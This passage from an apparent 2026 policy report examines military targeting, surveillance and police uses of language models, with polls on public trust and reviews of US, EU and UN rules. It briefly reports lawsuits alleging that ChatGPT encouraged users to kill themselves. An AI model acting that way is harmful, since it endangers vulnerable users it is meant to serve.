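Steckler and Sullivan mostly describe different kinds of adoption. Steckler's main example is autonomous drones, which need batteries, sensors, factories and new tactics. Steckler accepts that software is simpler to build and spread. The Pentagon can quickly buy access to a model for a million people, but changing how those people work can take as long as it does in a hospital. Targeting is an exception because Maven had already connected much of the data and commanders could order staff to use it. The premise that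 coercive uses arrive first therefore holds for targeting and some intelligence software, but not for the armed forces as a whole.

### Whether safeguards come later

The best-supported claim is that coercive uses arrive before adequate safeguards. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a research meeting called the Columbia Convening, concludes that organisations using large language models for intelligence, surveillance and targeting had not yet shown that their development was rigorous enough to support their safety claims. Claude became available on secret US networks in November 2024, but features that flag contradictory intelligence about a target were reportedly added to Maven only after the Minab strike in 2026. Police had been buying Draft One for at least a year before California required them to keep its first drafts.

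Classified tests may exist. Many safeguards are also much older than LLMs. Armed forces already had no-strike lists and the law of war, and police already needed warrants for many searches. But these rules developed when people did the work slowly.

Sullivan gives an example from the law on proportionality, which permits an attack if the expected civilian harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders judge each strike separately. In Gaza, Israeli AI systems that aren't known to be LLMs raised the number of targets identified from 50 a year to 100 a day. If each strike was lawful and killed one civilian, an army that attacked every target would have gone from killing 50 civilians a year to killing 100 a day without breaking the rule.

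Consumer chatbots were also released before they had adequate safeguards. Carlini describes lawsuits by families who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their relatives to kill themselves, and OpenAI acknowledged problems and promised changes after one such case. Those families could see the conversations and sue the company, whereas a family in Minab can't see the targeting file. Sullivan notes that secrecy rules and limits on government liability can protect military technology from such scrutiny.

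### Whether early uses are hard to undo

The order of events matters more when governments can't easily reverse a bad choice. Amodei describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't predict a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Contracts, infrastructure and habit could all make a choice hard to reverse. An agency that has moved its data onto one platform would have to rebuild its data connections to leave, and staff who learned the work with software may not know how to do it by hand.

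So far, agencies seem able to replace a model more easily than they can do without the function it serves. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months but kept Palantir and continued to use LLMs in Maven. After Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, the unit apparently moved the stored phone calls to another cloud and continued the surveillance.

Police and their suppliers have reversed some early choices. Anchorage police stopped using Axon's Draft One after a trial, and Axon added a way to save drafts once new laws required it. In the first case, the police could measure whether the tool saved time, and in the second, outsiders could see that drafts weren't being saved and legislators could act. Neither condition is common in secret programmes, so early military and intelligence uses are probably harder to undo than police ones.

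### The internet and GPS

Other technologies with military origins have brought broad benefits. The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the Pentagon funded from the 1960s, and opened fully to commercial traffic in the mid-1990s. One writer who helped break the news of that opening credited the internet with democratic benefits, but expected AI to differ because it was "far more exotic and inaccessible" (Common Dreams, 2018). That prediction looks poor now that a billion people use AI, although only a few companies can build the most capable models.

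Military control of GPS both hastened and delayed its civilian benefits. The Pentagon began the programme in 1973 and paid for satellites that no company was likely to fund. But it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000, and civilian receivers became up to ten times more accurate when this ended. The Pentagon had suspended the restriction during the 1991 Gulf War because it was short of military receivers and many of its troops were using civilian ones.

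Military funding, rather than commercial interest, also drove AI research in the decades after the late 1950s, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Private investors, by contrast, paid for most of the development of LLMs. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, which is 50 times the combined ceiling of the Pentagon's four prototype contracts. Military spending has therefore probably done little to speed up the civilian benefits of LLMs, and armed forces have been able to use the technology much sooner because civilians paid to develop it.

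Military demand could delay civilian benefits by taking scarce chips and engineers. There is little evidence of this so far, and in the clearest example of such competition, the demand came from a commercial project. Carlini cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which reports that Baidu employees working on drug discovery had to suspend their research and give up their chips so the company could build a rival to ChatGPT.

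### Defence as a social benefit

Protection from invasion and violent crime is a social benefit that poor people share, so contrasting coercive uses with social benefits can be misleading. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that 70 to 80 percent of Ukrainian drones reach their targets with AI-assisted navigation, compared with 10 to 20 percent without it. The navigation system isn't an LLM, but a Ukrainian family behind the front line may benefit from it more than from a better chatbot. Similarly, an LLM that finds an urgent trafficking report among thousands of tips may help someone who will never use an LLM.

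This is a strong reply to anyone who counts all military and police use as harm, but it doesn't show that a given use makes people safer. That needs evidence, just as a medical benefit does. Steckler writes that faster targeting in Iran has not led to strategic success. The randomised trial of Draft One did not find that it clearly saved time that officers could have spent on patrol. The benefits and harms may also go to different people. A model trained on Palestinians' phone calls may make an Israeli town safer, while Palestinians lose privacy and face wrongful arrests.

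### Speeding up protective technologies

If the order in which technologies arrive matters, governments and companies can try to change it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. This approach, called differential technology development, requires changing which technologies arrive first, but not stopping progress.

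Suppose a tool for searching private messages will be ready in 2027, but a reliable way to audit its use won't be ready until 2030. The tool could then be used for three years without reliable audits. Either delaying the tool by a year or finishing the audit system a year earlier would shorten this gap to two years. Delaying all AI research by a year would delay both, so the gap would still be three years.

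The same LLM can serve both purposes, as the Tibetan models could. Differential development therefore has to work mainly through the products and rules built around a model, such as software that looks for reasons not to attack a target, or audit logs that users can't erase.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei applies a similar idea to countries. He argues that defending against AI-powered drones, cyberattacks and surveillance will require comparably powerful AI, so democracies must not fall behind autocracies. He wants to deny China advanced chips and supply AI to democratic armed forces, but ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He would treat fully autonomous weapons with great caution but not ban them, because they may help defend a country like Ukraine.

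The argument is plausible for defence against invasion, where a weaker army can lose quickly. It is less convincing as protection against surveillance, because a democracy's lead over China doesn't protect Chinese citizens from their own police. A shortage of chips could slow that surveillance, but it could also slow Chinese medical research. Democracies can misuse the technology too, as Amodei acknowledges. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that authoritarian practices aren't confined to authoritarian states, and that AI can extend the reach of these practices, lower their cost and hide who is responsible for them.

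The share of research devoted to safety is one rough measure of how far the field is from favouring protection. Carlini reviewed the papers at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling and judged that about 80 percent aimed to make language models better. About 20 percent related to safety on a generous count, and about 10 percent on a stricter one. The imbalance may be smaller than these shares suggest, because better models can also improve safeguards. But even with more capable models, someone would still have to pay people to develop a method for auditing a police search tool.

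## Effects on public trust

Military, surveillance and police uses of large language models could lower public trust in the technology, and people who distrust it may be slower to accept it in hospitals and schools. These uses could therefore delay broad benefits even if they took no money, chips or engineers from civilian work.

### How these uses could lower trust

Fear of being watched could make people more guarded with AI. A patient who thinks the police might read a chatbot conversation may not mention using illegal drugs, and may get worse medical advice as a result.

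Some people object to whom a company sells to even if they have nothing to fear themselves. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* quotes a 62-year-old woman from Ohio who thought better of Anthropic after it refused the government's demands: "I don't want an AI maker that will bow down to anybody." Selected comments like this one show how people reason but can't be used to estimate how many agree.

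Visible errors could also make people distrust language models in unrelated uses. Someone who reads that Copilot's output to police included a football match that never took place has reason to doubt its tax advice too.

Secrecy can lower trust even when no error is known, because people have to guess what an agency does. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 American adults, found that 26 percent thought the government was monitoring their own text messages. Another 28 percent thought it was monitoring only other people's, and 29 percent weren't sure. About 81 percent wanted to require transparency about when and how the government uses AI to make decisions.

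### Trust in AI, in AI companies and in government

Trust in AI is low but fairly stable. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey from March, found that 21 percent of Americans think they can trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as in April 2025. Over the same period, the share using AI for research rose from 37 to 51 percent. Many people evidently use tools they don't fully trust, so distrust may delay AI's benefits less than one might expect.

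Trust in the people who run AI companies is also low. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in them and 24 percent had some or a lot.

The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies to manage it responsibly. On the separate question of misuse, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that only about a quarter of adults trusted the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them. ARI is an advocacy group, and a question that mentions abuse may encourage suspicion.

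Trust also varies between agencies. In YouGov's June survey, 31 percent said technology companies should never give customer data to the immigration agency ICE when it asks, compared with 16 percent for the FBI.

### Polls on targeting, surveillance and policing

Two polls from 2025 show American opinion before the Iran war and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Lange and Alper of Reuters described a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, and *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reported a Gallup survey. The table compares them with polls from 2026, including a Morning Consult poll for ITIF, a technology think tank, published as *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026).

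| Poll | Sample | Question | For the use | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | US adults | Using AI to determine the target of a military strike | 24% | 48% ("never") |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Morning Consult, February 25, 2026 | 1,976 adults | Whether AI mass surveillance is necessary for safety or too dangerous | 30% | 54% |
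| ARI, March 6–8, 2026 | 2,200 adults | Letting the government "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens" | 24% | 62% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults | "The military using AI to select military targets" | 36% | 51% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, same survey | 1,397 adults | "The military using AI in surveillance for security purposes" | 45% | 44% |
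| YouGov, June 15–18, 2026 | 1,003 adult citizens | Banning police use of facial recognition | 35% (against a ban) | 43% (for a ban) |

Opinion was evenly divided only on military surveillance. That question didn't specify whom the military would watch, and many respondents may have pictured foreign enemies. ARI asked specifically about American citizens, and most people were opposed. YouGov's respondents made a similar distinction. Sixty-one percent would accept the government monitoring a citizen's text messages only during a criminal investigation of that person, and just 5 percent would always accept it.

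The only question about police in the table concerns computer vision. None of the questions covers police reports written by an LLM, so the polls provide little evidence of how people view that use.

Quinnipiac polled people by phone about three weeks after the strike on the school in Minab. Opposition to AI targeting was only slightly higher than in the Reuters/Ipsos poll seven months earlier, and support was 12 points higher. But the polls used different wording, and "never" is stronger than "oppose", so comparing them can't show whether the strike changed anyone's mind.

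Views differ more by party than by most other characteristics of respondents. Republicans supported AI target selection by 56 to 27 percent in Quinnipiac's March poll, while Democrats opposed it by 72 to 20. Some of this gap may reflect trust in the current president. If so, it could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

### How wording changes the answer

Public opinion can shift from opposing autonomous weapons to supporting them when people are asked to consider foreign rivals. Gallup found that 39 percent of respondents supported the weapons and 48 percent opposed them. When it asked the same people to suppose that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent.

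A bipartisan majority also supports an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to a survey of 1,202 adults by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland in July and August 2025. This is compatible with Gallup's result, because a treaty would restrain rivals too. Mentioning China doesn't always lead people to favour fewer limits. In a March 2026 survey of 1,000 voters by Napolitan News Service, 43 percent thought limited regulation of AI companies was the bigger risk, while 33 percent chose strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead.

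Several pollsters asked about the dispute itself within about two weeks. YouGov (2026) polled Americans for The Economist, and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covered 1,541 registered voters.

| Poll | Choice | For the company | For the military | For a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, February 25 | Companies may restrict use, or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% | Not offered |
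| YouGov, March 6–9 | Companies may restrict use, or the military may use the tools as it wants | 44% | 25% | Not offered |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | The company decides, the military decides, or they compromise | 42% | 17% | 23% |
| Change Research, same survey | Anthropic's position or Defense Secretary Hegseth's | 47% | 31% | Not offered |

More people sided with the company every time, but the margin depended on the answers offered. When ARI asked what the government should do if a company refuses, the most popular answer, at 41 percent, was to negotiate limits or safeguards.

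Republican support for Anthropic was 43 percent in Morning Consult's poll, 24 percent in YouGov's, and 14 percent in Change Research's, which named Hegseth. Naming a Republican official probably contributed to these differences, and the timing may have too. Morning Consult finished its poll two days before President Trump publicly attacked Anthropic, when 56 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

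In a poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), 53 percent of 1,251 likely voters said the government should not be able to force companies to give it unrestricted access to AI for military operations. The figure rose to 66 percent when the same voters were asked about access for analysing citizens' personal data.

### Opinion in other countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. The polling company Ipsos ran it in January 2026, before the dispute became public. Respondents rated six military uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield" without human intervention.

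The fully autonomous system got the lowest average rating in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. These results are much more favorable than Morning Consult's finding that 21 percent of Americans would develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. The wording may explain part of the difference, since Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system attacking enemy units. An average above 4 also doesn't mean that most people approve.

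People who saw more benefits in AI were much more likely to support its military use. Those who saw more risks were also slightly more supportive, which surprised the researchers. One explanation they suggest is that people who consider AI powerful and dangerous don't want their own country to be without it.

Allison reports in the UK Defence Journal that a November 2025 British poll of 2,052 adults also found majority support in every age group for investment in AI and autonomous systems. Security fears may have contributed to this support, since the same poll found that Britons felt less safe than they had five years earlier.

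### ChatGPT and Claude after the Pentagon agreement

Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon came within about two days of each other. This was a natural experiment, meaning researchers could compare groups without having arranged the difference between them.

Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026) cites estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT about four times as often on Saturday, February 28, as on the day before. In the same estimates, one-star reviews rose by 775 percent, and Claude's US downloads roughly doubled in two days, growing by 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

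The effect on ChatGPT's usage was much smaller. Its daily US users were down only 2 percent from the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. When few people uninstall an app on a normal day, even a small number of extra uninstalls can be a large percentage increase.

ChatGPT was back in first place in the app store by March 9, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026), and 9to5Mac (2026) reported Claude in second. Some of the shift away from ChatGPT may have lasted longer. ChatGPT uninstalls were 413 percent higher in March than a year earlier and 132 percent higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures cited in AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites* (2026). But ChatGPT also had more users to lose than in 2025, and those users had better alternatives.

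The dispute was not the only cause. Claude ranked 124th in the App Store on January 28 and had already climbed about 100 places by February 22, helped by a Super Bowl advertisement. ChatGPT's share of daily US users of AI apps had fallen from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year before the dispute. The bombing of Iran also began on the day uninstalls jumped, so some people may have been reacting to the war.

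The timing is still good evidence that OpenAI's choice of customer angered some users, but not that they lost trust in AI, because many apparently moved to another chatbot. US forces were using Claude in Iran when people switched to it to protest against military AI.

### Employee protests in 2018 and 2026

Employees of Google and OpenAI organised an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder reported about 225 signers early on, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly 1,000. More than 100 Google AI employees separately wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean,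 asking for the same limits.

Fortune (2026) reported in March that employees of the two companies had also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left the company because of the controversy.

The protests had a modest effect. OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance but kept its contract, and Google signed its own in April. By early May, about 1,000 people had signed a letter against military use of Google's technology, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon was still using Google's models in October.

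The 2018 protest achieved more inside Google, which left Project Maven. One person Fortune interviewed said the company then closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise. Employees have sometimes changed what their own company does, but they did not stop the military from getting the technology in either year.

### Whether surveillance changes what people say online

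In YouGov's June survey, 25 percent of Americans said they had at some point decided not to post something or send a message because the government might be monitoring it, while 61 percent said they had not. Forty-six percent thought government surveillance generally discourages political speech online.

This is moderate evidence that surveillance silences some people. The answers depend on memory, and the question doesn't distinguish between withholding a political opinion and withholding a tasteless joke. It also covers a person's whole life, so much of the silence may predate LLMs. The answers could also understate the silence, since people may forget the times they held back or prefer not to admit them.

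The question didn't mention chatbots. People might be more open with a chatbot because no other person seems to be present, or more cautious because the company keeps a record. OpenAI could test this by checking whether questions about protests or drugs became less common after it disclosed in 2025 that it reports some users to the police. It would need to compare them with questions on harmless subjects, since who uses ChatGPT and why also change over time.

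### Other reasons for low trust

Americans also had other reasons to view AI negatively. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 percent expected it to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier, and 65 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community. Gallup (2026) found that young adults in particular had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs and how businesses use it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

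The timing of the decline isn't clear evidence that military use caused it either. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, a period that includes the dispute and the start of the Iran war. It was 53 percent in the poll Quinnipiac published at the end of September, after months of further news about Minab.

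The causation may also be reversed, with people opposing military AI because they already dislike AI. That would fit the link that Jungherr and colleagues found between seeing benefits in AI and supporting its military use. To show that coercive uses lower trust, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after such a use became public, and compare those who had heard about it with those who had not.

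## Laws and proposals for governing these uses

A contract that allows "any lawful use" of a language model leaves most of the limits to the law, much of which predates LLMs.

### The law of war

The law of war applies to an attack whether or not AI helped choose the target. It allows attacks only on military targets (distinction) and only if the expected civilian harm isn't excessive (proportionality), though no formula sets the limit. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if they learn that the target is civilian.

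Better software could make the duty of precaution stricter, because what is feasible depends on the time and information available. If Maven can compare a target's file with recent reports in seconds, an officer who skips that comparison can hardly argue that there was no time.

The law doesn't clearly require a person to approve each attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a machine alone could ever satisfy these duties. The law is also hard to enforce, because a commander who reasonably relied on a false summary may have committed no crime, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court.

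### What the Pentagon's directive covers

Directive 3000.09 adds procedures to these duties, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon must test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from the operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before troops receive them, but the deputy defense secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

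These procedures apply to weapons, and experts generally read them as excluding decision-support systems. A drone swarm that chooses its own targets would need the senior review, but the Pentagon could replace the LLM that summarises intelligence in Maven without that review, even if officers rely on the model's summaries for thousands of strikes.

The directive is also easy to change. The Pentagon must tell Congress about changes within 30 days but doesn't need its consent. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the government had published no new version by late that month, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію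 щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report.

### Surveillance law in the United States

The Fourth Amendment protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to read someone's private messages. In 2018 the Supreme Court extended this protection to phone-location records, ruling that obtaining a week of them from a phone company is a search.

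Government agencies have argued that buying records from a data broker isn't a search, because anyone could buy them. An agency may therefore be able to buy records that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. The Brennan Center reports that the military buys bulk datasets containing Americans' sensitive information without involving a judge, and that the intelligence agencies' internal rules don't meaningfully restrict such purchases.

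Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court approves the general procedures each year but doesn't approve individual targets. The programme also collects messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and agencies can search the results for an American's name. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for most of these searches failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 vote. Congress then renewed Section 702 until April 2026.

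The rules for searching this data suit a database better than a language model. They define a query as the use of terms to retrieve communications. An analyst who types an American's name has clearly made a query, but it is less clear what rule applies if a model reads every stored message and lists the people who seem angry at the government, since nobody entered a name. Congress could close this gap by treating any automated analysis that singles out an American as a search for that person.

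NSPM-11 also bars national-security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. This adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already forbidden and the memorandum doesn't outlaw buying data. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service, which is a fair criticism as far as purchased data is concerned.

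### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI, but it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as governments. If a company sells one LLM product to an army for targeting and to a police force for evaluating evidence, the Act covers only the police use.

The exclusion reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states. Those states must still obey the law of war and their own constitutions, but no EU regulator will test a French or German targeting system. The boundary could also cause disputes, because a government may describe monitoring protesters as national security when it looks more like policing.

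Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited police from using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. It also restricts live facial recognition in public to purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally requires advance approval from a judge or independent authority. Neither rule is specific to LLMs, but an LLM that scored people as likely criminals from their posts alone would probably break the first.

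Police systems that evaluate evidence or profile people during an investigation count as high-risk. Their suppliers must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Under the Act as originally passed, public authorities also have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. A postponement would therefore delay the rules and give police longer to install systems that qualify for the 2030 deadline.

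### Banning particular uses

The two limits that Anthropic wanted in its contract would be much stronger as a statute, because a law would bind every supplier and agency. It would also answer the Pentagon's objection that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the military uses AI. Congress has done very little on the subject, according to the Brennan Center. The draft House defence bill described earlier would at least cover software that influences decisions about force, and a Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

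A ban on mass surveillance would need to describe an operation that an auditor can recognise. For example, it could forbid agencies from running a model over the records of more than 1,000 Americans without a judge's approval. An agency could try to evade this limit by splitting a million people into 1,000 batches, so the law would have to count all batches in a project together. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, could check the logs, provided the agency kept complete ones and the president didn't dismiss the inspectors.

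A ban on autonomous killing could also rule out defenses that few people want to prohibit. Ships have used automatic guns against incoming missiles since the 1970s, because a sailor can't approve each shot in time. A narrower law could let machines attack missiles and drones but require a person to approve any attack on people, or on buildings and vehicles likely to contain them. Investigators could examine a captured or damaged weapon for the ability to choose human targets, but they might not be able to tell whether its owner had switched that ability on.

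The administration prefers to keep such choices within the executive branch. Its memorandum is meant to remove barriers to rapid deployment, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and holds commanders personally accountable for surveillance and speech. Accountability after a violation is useful, but it depends on someone discovering the violation.

### Warrants for purchased data

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop government agencies from buying certain kinds of sensitive data about Americans without legal process. The House passed a version by 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate didn't vote on it. The Brennan Center recommends the act as a good start.

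This proposal would change more than most because it would deprive agencies of purchased data for mass analysis. An agency can't easily show a judge why it suspects a million people. Compliance would also be relatively easy to verify, since purchases leave invoices and contracts that an auditor can examine without understanding the AI. But the proposal wouldn't control data that agencies already hold or collect themselves, such as tax records and intercepted calls, so it would complement limits on analysis instead of replacing them.

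The Biden administration opposed the bill in 2024, and opponents argue that it would stop American agencies from buying data that a foreign intelligence service can buy freely. That is a good reason to restrict the brokers as well, but not to exempt the government, because the government can arrest, prosecute and deport the people in the data, and a foreign service generally can't.

### Testing before deployment

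The Brennan Center wants Congress to require testing of military AI that threatens lives or civil liberties, before and during its use. For an LLM in a targeting system, testers could prepare files on real buildings, put outdated records in some files and measure how often the model or its users recommended a protected site as a target. Such a test might have revealed the weakness that contributed to the Minab strike.

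Showing that a system rarely makes errors takes many tests. If it makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need 300 flawless trials to show a rate below 1 percent, and 3,000 to show one below 0.1 percent. Over the roughly 13,000 strikes of the Iran campaign, a 1 percent error rate would mean 130 wrong strikes, and a 0.1 percent rate would mean 13. The tests would also have to resemble wartime conditions, and a new model would need new tests.

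The Pentagon's testing office is the obvious body to do this work, because it has access to classified systems. But the Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the office's staff and shut down most of its efforts to protect civilians. A legal duty to test would achieve little unless those cuts are reversed. Military officials can reasonably object that months of tests would leave troops with outdated models. A short, fixed set of tests for every new version, followed by continued testing in use, would address much of that objection.

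The older safeguards were also easy to set aside. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national-security AI required some testing for privacy risks, but it let agencies waive protections that would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency in a hurry could claim this about almost any delay. A stricter rule would require an official outside the programme to approve each waiver, set an end date for it and report it to Congress.

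### Logs and incident reports

A useful targeting log would record the model's version, the sources it received and their dates, its output, and how long a person reviewed that output before deciding. California already requires a simpler record for police reports, where agencies must keep the first AI draft. In Minab, a targeting log could have shown whether the LLM handled the school's file at all, which is still not publicly known.

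If every command had to file an incident report whenever AI recommended striking a protected site, even if staff caught the error in time, the Pentagon could find a recurring fault before it killed anyone. These near misses are especially useful because there should be many more of them than disasters. But officers may hide them if reporting could damage their careers, so the system has to protect them from punishment unless they were reckless.

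Congressional committees and inspectors general could examine classified logs, and the public could receive yearly totals. Although there is a strong case for not publishing the details of targets, secrecy is a weak reason not to record them. Logs would make it much harder to claim afterwards that nobody knows what the software did. They can't prove that a review was careful, since an officer might leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

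### Procurement rules

Governments can also write conditions into their purchase contracts, which is faster than passing a law. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless the vendor supplies error rates for the intended task, provides usable logs and gives independent testers the right to examine it. This may be the most practical safeguard for small police forces, because a state could negotiate one set of terms for all of them.

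Procurement rules can give a government more control over a model without adding any check on the government. According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 requires contracts to stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. That protects troops from losing a tool in the middle of a battle, but it could also prevent a supplier from withdrawing a model after discovering its use in an atrocity. Allowing suppliers to withdraw a model once an inspector general or a court had confirmed a violation would preserve most of the protection for troops.

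The next administration can quickly rewrite procurement rules, and the agency that signs a contract is usually the one that checks whether its terms are met. The rules work best when the agency wants a safeguard that the supplier might otherwise neglect, and worst when the agency itself wants to avoid the safeguard.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members add protocols on particular weapons, most recently in 2003. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

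In September 2026 the members agreed on a text on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It describes them as weapons and components that together identify, select and engage a target with force, without a human operator intervening. Maven falls outside this description as long as an officer orders each strike.

An earlier version of the text would have applied more directly to systems like Maven. The United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. InternetUA, citing the same report, adds that the two countries spent about 15 hours changing the text and removed requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably. Each brought about ten lawyers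 to a closed session, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, so the account is fairly well supported, though its sources may favour a treaty.

Most governments wanted to go further, and on October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so the vote can't overrule the five opponents.

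The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from November 16 until early on Saturday, November 21. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposed task for the next two years changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| October draft | Negotiate, with a draft protocol finished by 2028 |
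| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The final text contains no promise of a protocol or any prohibition, and either Russia or the United States can veto a binding result in 2028. Both have said they prefer voluntary guidelines, and they argue that existing law is enough. Halfway through the conference, 98 countries wanted binding rules, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group.

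Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate does go further than the previous one, because experts are now meant to formulate the instrument itself rather than only "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). But the countries that weakened the text have as much power over the next round as they had over this one.

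Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. That would avoid a veto and might make the weapons less acceptable. But the largest military powers stayed out of both treaties, and five European countries near Russia left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared an attack.

### Wider agreements on military AI

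Decision-support software fits better into the broader talks at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding document at the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, Reuters reported. The United States and China declined. Signatories committed to little more than human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command, so the two countries' refusal suggests that even voluntary commitments had become harder to agree on.

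António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026. Al Jazeera reported that on November 23, two days after the Geneva conference, he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The call covers AI in general and has no legal force. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

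### How countries could check each other

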